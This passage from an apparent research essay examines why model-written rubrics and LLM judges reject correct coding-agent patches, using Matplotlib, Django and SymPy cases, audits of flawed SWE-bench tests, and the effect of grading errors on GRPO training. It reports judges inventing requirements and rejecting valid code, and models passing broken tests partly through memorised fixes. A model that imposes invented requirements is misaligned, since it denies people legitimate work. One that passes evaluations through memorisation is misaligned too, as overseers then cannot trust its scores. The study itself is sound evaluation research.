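The wording of such a criterion also affects which valid solutions it accepts. A programmer could save the stream that `LOG_WARNING()` returns in a variable and write each line to it, which would also keep the whole warning together if its destination changed. A criterion requiring that "every line of a warning goes through `LOG_WARNING()`" would accept this solution, but one requiring a single chained statement would wrongly reject it. FrontierCode checks for this kind of rigidity by writing valid alternative solutions and confirming that they pass.

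### The project's standard or a model's guess

When a project's maintainer says they would refuse a patch, as with the `LOG_WARNING()` blocker, that is strong evidence of what the project requires, even if the request should have been clearer. The same objection from a rubric generator would only be a prediction of what a maintainer might say.

The criteria in *SWE-TRACE* about where and how to edit are predictions of this kind. METR's finding that maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests doesn't justify such criteria, because a model's rubric might reject different patches.

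A model can still have good grounds for its guess when a style guide, an automatic formatting rule or a consistent pattern in the existing code shows the project's standard. If every multi-line message in jsonschema already used a single chained statement, a model that had read the repository could reasonably expect new ones to do the same. Yao and colleagues similarly instruct the model that writes their selection rubrics not to use vague terms such as "best practice" without defining the evidence, and not to reward a behaviour just because most attempts share it.

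The reference patch is weaker evidence of a project's standards, because it shows one solution the maintainers accepted but little about which others they would have refused. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that open-source requests often come with long discussions between maintainers and contributors. A contributor can learn an unstated requirement from these discussions, while an agent with a single attempt has to infer it from the request and the code.

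Strict grading is fairer when the request states the requirements. *KAT-Coder-V2.5* rewrites its training tasks using the reference patch and the tests, so that each description states the expected behaviour and the interfaces the solution must respect. But Cursor's researchers point out that real requests are often brief and allow several designs. The median task description in their benchmark, built from Cursor engineers' work, has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks they examined. An agent trained only on complete instructions would get little practice at working out what a project expects.

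Asking maintainers to write every rubric would avoid much of the guessing, but it would take too many hours at the scale of training. At 40 hours per task, FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours. At that rate, the roughly 60,000 tasks in *SWE-TRACE* would take 2.4 million hours.

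## When a rubric is stricter than the tests, which one is right?

When a patch passes the hidden tests but scores low on a rubric, either the patch has a fault that the tests missed or the rubric includes criteria that the task doesn't require. Someone has to compare each failed criterion with the specification to find out, because the same rubric can contain both criteria that catch real faults and criteria that go beyond the task. Raghavendra and colleagues print three such patches with their full rubrics.

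### A crash replaced by an empty box

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, can place a small chart, called an inset, inside a larger one. A user reported that Matplotlib crashed when saving a figure with an inset and cropping the image tightly around its contents.

Before a tight save, Matplotlib calls a locator, the code that works out where the inset belongs. The locator needs a renderer, the component that draws the figure and measures sizes in pixels. The error trace in imfits' *An Error in Colorbar Plots with Jupyter Notebook*, a page about the same crash in another Python package, shows Matplotlib calling the locator without a renderer. The locator then tries to get one through its link to the figure, but the link is empty and the program crashes.

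A patch by Qwen3-32B returns a box of zero width and height whenever the renderer is missing. This stops the crash, but Matplotlib uses the box to position the inset, so the inset is in the wrong place in the saved image. The hidden test creates an inset and saves the figure but doesn't check the image, so the patch passes.

The rubric for this task has 22 criteria, and Raghavendra and colleagues point to four that the empty box violates: the inset must keep its position and size, the fix must work for sizes given in inches or as percentages, it must work in a tight save, and existing programs that use insets must keep working. The bug report mentions only the crash, but anyone who saves a chart with an inset wants the inset in the picture, so on these points the rubric is right and the test is too lenient.

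Four other criteria dictate how to write the fix. In different words, they require the patch to fill in the locator's empty link to the figure, so that the locator can find a renderer for itself. The project did something else. Matplotlib's *inset_locator.py*, as released in version 3.10.7, gets the renderer directly and never fills in the link:

```python
if renderer is None:
    renderer = fig._get_renderer()
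```

Matplotlib's own code fails all four criteria if they are read literally. The fix they require may not be enough, because a later line passes the same missing renderer to another function.

The table shows how the two solutions would score if all 22 criteria had equal weight and the judge read them literally.

| | Empty-box patch | Matplotlib's own code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 criteria about the inset's behaviour | Fails all | Meets all |
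| 4 criteria about filling in the link | Fails all | Fails all |
| 14 other criteria | Meets all | Meets all |
| Score on the full rubric | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Score without the criteria about the link | 0.78 | 1.00 |

With the 0.7 threshold, the full rubric correctly rejects the empty-box patch and accepts Matplotlib's code. But removing only the four overstrict criteria would let the empty-box patch pass, so the rubric rejects it partly for the wrong reasons. For the rubric to reject the patch for its real fault, the criteria about the inset's behaviour would need more weight, or one of them would have to be a blocker like those in FrontierCode.

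Two of the four criteria about the link come from the file change axis. The other two come from the runtime and spec alignment axes, which are supposed to cover behaviour, so dropping the file change axis would fix only half of the problem.

The patch for the Django bug is another case where the tests were too lenient. It doesn't change the `ordered` property, but removes the ordering from any query that gains an annotation (a calculated value such as a count). If a programmer sorts a query by name and then adds a count, the sorting disappears. That breaks the rubric's rule about queries that the programmer has explicitly ordered.

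### A test that nobody asked for

The remaining example concerns pickling, Python's method for turning an object into data that a program can store and load later. Pickling a Matplotlib figure failed if the user had aligned its axis labels. Matplotlib tracks aligned charts in a class called `Grouper`, using weak references, which point to an object without keeping it in memory. Python can't pickle weak references, so the patch adds two methods to `Grouper` that convert them to ordinary references for storage and back on loading.

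The rubric contradicts itself about where to make this fix. One criterion allows a change to either `Grouper` or the figure's own pickling methods, but another requires a change to `figure.py`, which the patch doesn't touch. An agent that changes only `Grouper` can therefore lose marks for a fix the rubric explicitly allows.

Another criterion requires a new test that reproduces the bug, although the bug report doesn't request one. The paper prints one set of instructions for agents that write patches, as part of its patch similarity method. They say that the test files need no changes and that the agent should edit only other files. A reminder before submission says to undo any edits to test files. Qwen probably worked under the same instructions, in which case it could meet the criterion only by disobeying them.

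The demand would be reasonable for an ordinary contribution, since many projects expect a test with every bug fix. Whether it is too strict depends on what the person or agent was asked to do, which a rubric writer who sees only the bug report and the repository can't know.

The patch also has a fault that the rubric misses. If a program deletes one of the aligned charts before pickling the figure, the patch can store an empty value in its place. Loading the figure would then fail, because Python can't make a weak reference to an empty value. The closest criterion covers charts deleted between pickling and loading, but that case is harmless because the stored copy no longer depends on the originals. The rubric also requires an unnecessary test and a particular file.

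### Useful and unhelpful failures

To see how common each kind of failure is, Raghavendra and colleagues read through attempts and rubrics and drew up 18 labels for failed criteria, nine for useful objections and nine for unhelpful ones. Three of the unhelpful labels come closest to what overstrict means here:

- **Over-specified fix:** the criterion demands one implementation when the specification allows several.
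- **API over-strict:** it penalises a harmless change to the code's interface or structure, even though the code behaves as it should.
- **Spec clash:** it contradicts the task description, the reference patch or the hidden tests, for example by forbidding something that the reference patch does.

Several labels for useful complaints have a counterpart for unhelpful ones. A complaint that the repair is in the wrong file is useful if the change belongs elsewhere ("wrong layer") but unhelpful if either place would do ("over-specified fix"). A complaint about a changed interface is useful if existing programs depend on the old one ("API break"). In both cases the labeller has to decide what the specification permits, so the labels help organise the disagreement but don't settle it.

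GPT-5 applied the labels to criteria from 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. When the rubric and the tests agreed about a patch, 78% of the rubric's verdicts were useful. When the tests accepted a patch and the rubric scored it below 0.7, 54% of the failed criteria were useful. These mostly concerned patches that missed the root cause of the bug or left out edge cases.

GPT-5 labelled failed criteria rather than rejected patches, so the 46% is not a rate of false rejections, and the audit can't establish that rate. Suppose 15 rejected patches failed 100 criteria in total, 54 of them serious and useful and 46 unhelpful. If every patch failed at least one of the useful criteria, every rejection could be right. But if the 54 useful failures came from six bad patches and the 46 unhelpful ones from nine good patches, nine of the 15 rejections would be wrong.

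Besides overstrict criteria, the 46% includes redundant criteria, which penalise a fault that another criterion already covers, and scoring errors, where the patch actually met the criterion. A redundant criterion makes the score too low even when the fault is real.

Another problem is that GPT-5 labelled these criteria after serving as the judge that marked them as failed. It used more reasoning as a labeller, but it could easily have repeated a misunderstanding of the code. Labels from a few experienced developers, even for a small sample, would be much stronger evidence.

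GPT-5 used the task description, the hidden tests and the reference patch together as its standard, which could bias the result in either direction. All the disputed patches had passed the tests, so relying on the tests could lead GPT-5 to dismiss a valid objection as unhelpful. Relying on the reference patch could instead lead it to favour the rubric's objection when the rubric happens to describe the same solution. In the scikit-learn task, for example, GPT-5 would probably call a criterion requiring the deprecation warning useful.

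The audit suggests that when a rubric is stricter than the tests, its objections are not mostly noise but still need checking. Such cases are a minority, since most patches that passed the tests scored well above the threshold.

### When the tests are wrong

Hidden tests are a less reliable standard than their role in benchmarks suggests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of these tasks.

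In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, so they rejected many working solutions. One task is to make Pylint's diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the reference patch introduced and the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs.

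Another 18.8% had tests that checked for features the description didn't mention. A SymPy task describes one bug in `nthroot_mod`, but the reference patch fixed three, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of all 500. That is still a lot for a set that developers screened in 2024 to remove such problems. A reviewer who has seen only the reference patch can easily overlook a test that rejects other correct solutions.

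Overly strict tests can reject a correct patch that the rubric approves. In studies that treat the tests as the truth, the rubric then looks too lenient. Overly strict tests can't explain the opposite disagreement, in which the rubric rejects a patch that the tests accept.

A stricter rubric is more likely to be right where the tests check too little. The evidence comes mainly from SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

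Some tests enforce details the description leaves open, while others cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes. Engineers named weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the investigator agents. Some descriptions leave out requirements the tests check, or point towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

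*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit written as a blog post the day after OpenAI's recommendation, put more emphasis on weak tests. It covers 100 randomly chosen tasks and draws on analysis by Claude. The most common problem it reported was that tests barely checked the requested behaviour. For example, one task for the forum software NodeBB is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. A rubric that required registration to work without an email address would be correct, even though it would be stricter than these tests.

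In another task, the tests require incorrect behavior. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. For the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], it should return true, but the test expects false. No patch can satisfy both the description and the test, so a rubric based on the description would be right to reject any patch that passes the test.

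The audits also show how models can pass tests that no one could fairly expect them to pass. The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro has risen to 80.3%. A model that failed the 30% of tasks that are broken could score at most 70%, so the top model must be passing at least a third of them. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and memory could explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them requires an `edit_only` parameter, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

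### How much the written request can settle

Some demands that look too strict are legitimate because the request contains them. To make its tests fairer, SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task, including details of how the reference patch works. If the list names a class, a criterion can require that class and still be faithful to the specification, even if the name is arbitrary. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objects that these lists often go far beyond what the tests need. The lists reduce the number of unfair tests by ruling out solutions that a developer could otherwise have chosen.

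When the request doesn't specify a behavior, the surrounding code may still show whether it is required. OpenAI gave its investigator agents access to each repository because nearby code and established conventions often resolve an apparent ambiguity. The repository does not support the criteria about the locator's link, because the existing code allows but does not require using that link to get a renderer.

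A more direct check, which FrontierCode also uses, is to look for a valid patch that fails the criterion. Matplotlib's own code is valid but fails the criteria about the link. No valid patch can fail the criterion that the inset must keep its position, because any patch that violates it leaves the user with a wrong picture. The check is harder when the criterion concerns code quality. METR's maintainers rejected many working patches because the code was poor, so a criterion that looks like a style preference may reflect the project's real standards.

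### What human fixes score

Reference patches make it possible to run a version of this check across a whole benchmark. Raghavendra and colleagues had seven models write rubrics, then used the rubrics to grade the human-written reference patches for SWE-bench Verified. The table also shows how many tasks Qwen3-Coder solved when each model's rubrics were used to choose among Qwen3-Coder's 16 patches. There is no comparable figure for GPT-5's rubrics.

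| Rubric writer | Average score of human fixes | Tasks solved by selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87 | about 54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | about 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | about 54 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.80 | about 45 |
| Code World Model | 0.80 | about 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | about 43 |

If the human fixes were perfect and the judge made no mistakes, the fixes would lose marks only because of overstrict criteria. Unnecessary requirements would then make up at least 13% of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's rubrics and at least 33% in Qwen3-32B's. The true shares could be higher because a criterion that describes the human fix doesn't lower its score, even if it rejects every alternative.

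Several other things can lower the scores. The judge can misread a patch, and human fixes can have faults, as METR's maintainers found in patches their projects had already merged. A human fix may also do more than the task describes, like the SymPy patch that repaired three bugs. Given a description of only one bug, a rubric that penalises unrelated changes would be right to mark it down. SWE-bench also stores the human fix separately from its tests, so if the judge saw only the fix, it would fail a criterion that requires a new test, even if the contributor had written one.

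Missing rubrics don't seem to explain the low scores. Code World Model produced a readable rubric for only 69.4% of tasks. If the other tasks had counted as zeros, its average score could not have exceeded 0.69, but it was 0.80.

The scores may be higher because models have memorized some of the human fixes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models about SWE-bench Verified tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the file, the method and a code comment from an Astropy fix word for word. A model that has memorized the human fix can write a rubric that suits it, even without access to the project's history. The human fix then scores well, while correct alternatives may score lower than they would if the model had not seen the fix. Opus's 0.87 could therefore understate how strict its rubrics would be on new code.

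A rubric that gives human fixes high scores isn't necessarily useful. A rubric with only easy criteria, such as adding no new dependencies, would give full marks to every human fix, but also to most bad patches. Rubrics written by Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Coder gave human fixes almost the same score, 0.81 and 0.80, but Gemini's were far better for choosing patches.

An average can also hide many rejections. If four-fifths of the human fixes scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.5, the average would be 0.82, the same as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a threshold of 0.7 would reject one human fix in five.

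Comparing rubric writers is more informative than looking at any single score, because the human fixes are the same whichever model writes the rubric. Flaws in those fixes therefore can't easily explain why they average 0.87 with Opus's rubrics and 0.67 with Qwen3-32B's. Most of that gap must come from the rubrics. Either Qwen's criteria demand more things that the human fixes lack, or their wording causes the judge to make more mistakes.

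## Does the excess strictness come from the rubric or from the judge?

A correct patch can lose points because a criterion requires something the task doesn't, or because the judge misreads the code. The score looks the same either way, but the fixes differ. In the SymPy example, Patch A loses three points for not setting `kern` at the top of the function. The judge is right about the code, so a better judge would deduct the same points, and only changing the rubric would help. If the judge had instead wrongly concluded that Patch A returns incorrect expressions for similar strings, the criterion would be fair and a better judge would fix the problem.

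A researcher can separate the two causes by changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed, or the reverse. Either way, the patches must be correct, or some of the rejections will be justified. Much of the evidence about judges comes from short programs graded without a rubric, so any false rejections there come from the judge.

### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The programs came in pairs, one correct and one buggy, from the public benchmarks HumanEval, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) and QuixBugs. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the longest required an explanation and a corrected program.

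The models often rejected correct programs, and the longest prompt usually made this worse. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 of 164 correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 120 when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to zero.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these false rejections. In nearly half, the model judged the program's logic to be wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model applied a requirement it had invented, so a judge can be too strict even without a rubric.

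### What the replication changed

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six current models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Farrag used the same programs and prompts, added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, and checked whether the programs labelled correct really were.

Many of the labels had never been properly checked. Each MBPP test defined a function containing three assertions (statements that must be true if the program works), but the released code never called that function, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 distinct tasks, so one mislabelled program could count against a model several times.

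One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A model that rejected this program would be right, but the original scoring would count that as a false rejection.

Farrag first audited the labels with the strongest public tests available. A later search for counterexamples, mostly among programs the models had rejected, found 79 programs that were labeled correct and had passed the audit but failed on valid inputs. The table shows the share of programs labeled correct that the models rejected at each stage.

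| Models and labels | Verdict only (%) | Explain and fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original scoring | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Farrag's six models, original scoring | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7 | 5.9 |

In the replication, asking for an explanation and a fix still multiplied the rate of false rejections by 1.37 under the same scoring, compared with 1.45 in the original study. But false rejections are far less common than Jin and Chen's figures suggested. On short programs, current models reject roughly one correct program in 27 when they give only a verdict, and one in 17 when they also give an explanation and a fix.

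The fall from 60.7% to 20.3% is most likely due to newer models, though the sampling settings and system prompt also changed. Both figures use the same labels, so better labels can't explain the fall. The further fall to 5.9% comes largely from the corrected labels. Farrag did not rescore the original models' answers with those labels, so those models' true rate of false rejection is unknown.

The adjudicated figures may be slightly too low, because a defective program that every model accepted could still count as correct. They also average over models with very different rejection rates. With audited labels and the longest prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

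Concern about harsh judges predates both studies. Farrag cites 2025 work by Crupi and colleagues, who found that models underestimated the correctness of human-written Java and Python code. The replication is a reason not to apply such older rates to current judges.

### The choice of judge can matter more than bug-catching suggests

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware circuits. Simulation confirmed which module in each pair was correct. The models rejected between 1.8% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 58.8% (GPT-4.1) of the correct modules. Yet 11 of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, so comparing those 11 only by the bugs they caught would show little difference between them.

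Some rejections were based on misunderstandings of Verilog, and others on invented requirements about timing or how a circuit should reset, similar to those Jin and Chen found.

The order of explanation and verdict also mattered. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to trace the code before giving a verdict, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules. Asking models to trace the code after the verdict didn't help. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, which may be one reason their requests for explanations didn't help.

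### Giving the judge better evidence

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges on real repository patches with different evidence. In one condition, each judge received an organised but not independently checked summary of the changes, the requirements they seemed to cover and the work that might be missing. In the other, it also received the official test results. The table gives the share of 32 acceptable patches by GPT-5.4 that each judge rejected.

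| Judge | Unchecked summary (%) | With official test results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 44 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 0 |

When given the test results, five of the six judges rejected fewer acceptable patches, and all six caught more defective ones. But the same tests had decided which patches counted as acceptable, so the judges effectively had the answer, and Guo and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. Without the official tests, their automatic system still rejected 21 of the 32 acceptable patches. It ran static checks and generated tests first, then passed unresolved cases to Llama 3.1 8B, which caused 19 of those 21 rejections.

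Judges that saw only the patch rejected almost no acceptable patches, because they accepted nearly everything, including patches with serious omissions. Adding the unchecked summary made them catch more defects but also reject more good work. A model-written rubric can have the same effect, since it also draws the judge's attention to possible faults that nobody has confirmed. In such cases the excess strictness comes from both, because the rubric includes a doubtful objection and the judge can't tell that it is doubtful.

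Less decisive evidence reduces false rejections less. When Farrag showed models the results of running the examples in each requirement, false rejections fell by only 1.5 percentage points with the audited labels and did not clearly change with the adjudicated labels.

### Changing one side at a time

When judges work from a rubric, their quality seems to matter less than the rubric writer's, at least among strong models. Raghavendra and colleagues kept Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and changed the judge that used them to choose among Qwen3-Coder's patches. The chosen patches solved 52.6% of tasks with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 55.0% with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Each figure has a margin of about 2.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Keeping the judge and replacing a strong rubric writer with a weak one lowered the share of tasks solved by 9 to 11 points.

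This comparison is biased toward the conclusion that rubrics matter more, because the judges were all recent OpenAI models while the writers varied much more in ability. It also measures how often good patches are selected, not how often they are wrongly rejected. If a judge wrongly fails every patch on the same criterion, the best patch still ranks first.

A larger comparison outside repository work supports the same conclusion. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to pick the better of two answers to each of 1,147 requests, about a quarter of which involved coding. Each model did this once with a rubric it had written itself and once with one written by people. The human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, went from 57.8% to 84.9%.

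One user asked for Java code that converts SQL queries to the format of another database, MongoDB, "to handle all the cases". The human-written rubric rewarded an answer that described this as unrealistic and handled a defined subset of cases. The model-written rubric led the judge to reject that answer because it required a particular library and design pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. Zhang and colleagues classed 13.7% of model-written criteria as rigid but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of human-written ones. That difference can't explain the whole gap in accuracy, because the model-written rubrics also left out about half or more of the criteria that people considered essential.

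Judges make mistakes even when the criteria are sound. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check coding agents' work against criteria that people had validated. The best judge, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on criteria the agent had met and on criteria it hadn't. Human annotators averaged 90.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.7%.

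The harm from such errors depends on how the marks are combined. Suppose a judge grades a perfect patch on 20 equally weighted criteria and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing each one. The patch would score below a threshold of 0.7 only about once in 400 gradings. If it had to pass every criterion, the same judge would reject it 88% of the time. Real errors are probably less independent than this, because a judge that misunderstands what a patch does may fail it on many criteria at once.

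The most direct evidence on repository patches comes from Google's internal code. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Shi and colleagues had a model draft a rubric for each of 48 bugs, using the reference patch, and two experts then revised each draft. A model judged 115 patches that had passed the tests. Among the 70% on which human raters agreed, it recognised 94% of the valid patches and wrongly rejected about 6%. The sample is small and leaves out the contested cases, but it suggests that a judge with an expert-revised rubric rejects few clearly valid patches.

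### Why consistent grading does not make a criterion fair

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5 mark 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, five times each. The marks varied on 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's criteria and 9% of Qwen3-32B's. Similarly, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that uses rubrics to grade agents' work on repositories, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same mark in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 items.

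These results show that the criteria are worded clearly enough to leave the judge little room for doubt, but not that they are fair. The Matplotlib rubric requires a patch to fill in the locator's link to the figure, which Matplotlib's own code doesn't do, so an accurate judge would fail that code every time.

Agreement between repeated verdicts can also hide the judge's errors. Mahmud sampled three models five times on each module, and each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of modules. Taking the majority verdict didn't improve the results, because the models kept making the same mistakes.

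*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when the rubric for exam questions contained the official answer, changing the judge's reasoning effort moved scores by at most 0.006. If an official answer had been wrong, the judges would presumably have agreed just as closely on the wrong scores.

Inconsistent marks are still a useful warning because they often indicate vague wording. They may also partly explain why human fixes averaged only 0.67 under Qwen3-32B's rubrics, compared with 0.82 under Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But even if the human fixes lost every mark on the 9% of criteria whose marks varied, that would account for only about 9 points of the 15-point gap. The rest would have to come from criteria that the judge consistently marks as failed, either because they demand too much or because it misreads them the same way each time.

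### From short programs to repository patches

Farrag limits the replication's conclusions to short, self-contained functions, and there are reasons to expect different rates for repository patches. A judge of a short function sees the whole program and the whole requirement, while Raghavendra and colleagues' judge sees only the changed lines. One Matplotlib criterion requires that the program can call the locator repeatedly without an error, which is hard to verify without reading the surrounding code. A judge that assumes code it can't see is faulty will reject more good patches.

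A rubric also narrows the judge's task to deciding whether the patch meets each stated criterion. The models in Jin and Chen's study had no rubric, so they had to decide everything that the requirement implied, which gave them room to invent demands. Using a rubric should reduce the demands that the judge invents, but any that the rubric writer invented remain. The low rates in Farrag's study are therefore encouraging about current models' ability to read code, but they don't measure how often a complete rubric system rejects correct patches.

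Giving the judge tools may not solve the problem either. In an exploratory test, Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, execute code while it reviewed the HumanEval programs. The agent rejected 18.2% of the programs that the audit had labelled correct, compared with an average of 8.8% for the six models without tools. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own fix and not the submitted program, so it never tested whether the fault it had reported was real.

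## What false rejections do to the agent being trained

When a correct patch loses marks, the effect on training depends on how the other attempts at the same task score, whether the rubric or the judge is at fault. Some mistakes that look serious in an audit therefore have no effect on training, while some that look minor have a larger effect than the audit suggests.

### Which errors cancel out

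Suppose a rubric has total weight W, and its writer adds an overstrict criterion of weight v that every attempt fails. Each attempt keeps the points it had, but the total rises to W + v, so every score Sᵢ becomes cSᵢ, where c = W/(W + v). The group's mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor:

$$A_i' = \frac{cS_i - c\,\operatorname{mean}(S)}{c\,\operatorname{std}(S)} = \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(S)} = A_i$$

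A criterion that every attempt fails leaves the advantages unchanged, so the agent learns what it would have learned without the criterion. The same is true of a criterion that every attempt meets, because it raises every score by the same amount.

The cancellation is only partial if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes one such variant, Dr. GRPO. Cursor's method and CER also leave out the division. The factor c then remains in the advantages and makes each update smaller. With the two unreachable must-have criteria added to the ten-point SymPy rubric, c is 10/16, so updates would still point in the right direction but be about 38% smaller. Under the margin reward in *SWE-TRACE*, which ranks every passing attempt above every failing one, an unreachable criterion weakens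 the rubric's influence but not the tests'.

Yao and colleagues work out how accurate scores have to be when only comparisons within a group matter. Let Vᵢ be the probability that attempt i will end in success. For training with CER, it is enough that

$$S_i = V_i + b$$

where the error b can be any size but must be the same for every attempt in the group. For selection, only the order within each pair has to be right:

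$$\operatorname{sgn}(S_i - S_j) = \operatorname{sgn}(V_i - V_j)$$

An overly strict criterion violates the training condition when some correct attempts meet it and others don't. It does the most damage when it also causes a wrong attempt to score higher than a correct one.

### An invented group of four attempts

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a new, invented task. A fifth of the rubric's weight is on an overstrict criterion that requires a change in a particular file. Attempts A and B are correct, and C and D are wrong. A and C change the required file, while B and D change a different one. The table shows each attempt's advantage under three rewards: the full rubric, the same rubric without the file criterion, and the margin reward with g = 0.6 and tests that judge all four attempts correctly.

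| Attempt | Rubric score | Advantage, full rubric | Advantage, no file criterion | Advantage, margin reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, expected file) | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| B (correct, other file) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| C (wrong, expected file) | 0.875 | 0.44 | −0.15 | −0.77 |
| D (wrong, other file) | 0.50 | −1.60 | −1.58 | −1.20 |

If a developer used the full rubric only to choose a patch, the mistake would do no harm, because A ranks first and is correct. But in training, B scores barely above the mean of 0.794, so GRPO reinforces the wrong attempt C about 13 times as strongly as the correct attempt B. Without the file criterion, GRPO would reinforce A and B equally and slightly discourage C.

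The margin reward largely fixes this. A and B pass the tests and receive 1.00 and 0.92, while C and D fail and receive 0.35 and 0.20, so B's advantage is now close to A's.

This fix fails if the group contains only A and B. Both pass, so their rewards differ by 0.2 × (1 − g). The standard deviation is half that difference, so GRPO gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1 for any g below 1. Even at g = 0.99, when the rubric barely affects the reward, the agent would learn to avoid B's correct repair as strongly as if it had failed.

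The penalty is heavier for rarer solutions. Suppose every attempt in a group is correct and a share q of them meets the overstrict criterion. If the attempts score the same on everything else, their advantages are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} \ \text{ for those that meet it,} \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} \ \text{ for those that fail it}$$

Neither expression includes the criterion's weight. If one of eight agents in a group fixes the bug in an unexpected file, its attempt gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

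Without the division, as in CER, the advantages for A and B alone would be +0.1 and −0.1. CER's filter would keep this group, because the file criterion alone makes a difference of 0.20, just above the threshold of 0.18.

If the tests also wrongly fail B, the margin makes the problem worse. B's reward falls to 0.32, below C's 0.35, and their advantages become −0.47 and −0.38, so GRPO discourages the correct repair more than the wrong one. This could easily happen when the tests and the rubric both require the solution in the reference patch.

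### Random false rejections mostly slow learning

Most experiments on imperfect verifiers use random errors. The researcher starts with a reliable verifier and reverses some of its verdicts by chance, regardless of what the attempt contains. Let a be the probability that the verifier rejects a correct attempt, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Correct attempts then receive an average reward of 1 − a and wrong ones an average of b. The difference is

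$$J = (1 - a) - b = 1 - a - b$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. As long as J is positive, correct attempts do better on average and training should push the agent in the right direction.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this on 10,239 Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO in groups of eight, repeated each setting five times, and measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved on its first try. It solved about 12.8% before training.

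| False rejections (%) | False acceptances (%) | J | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
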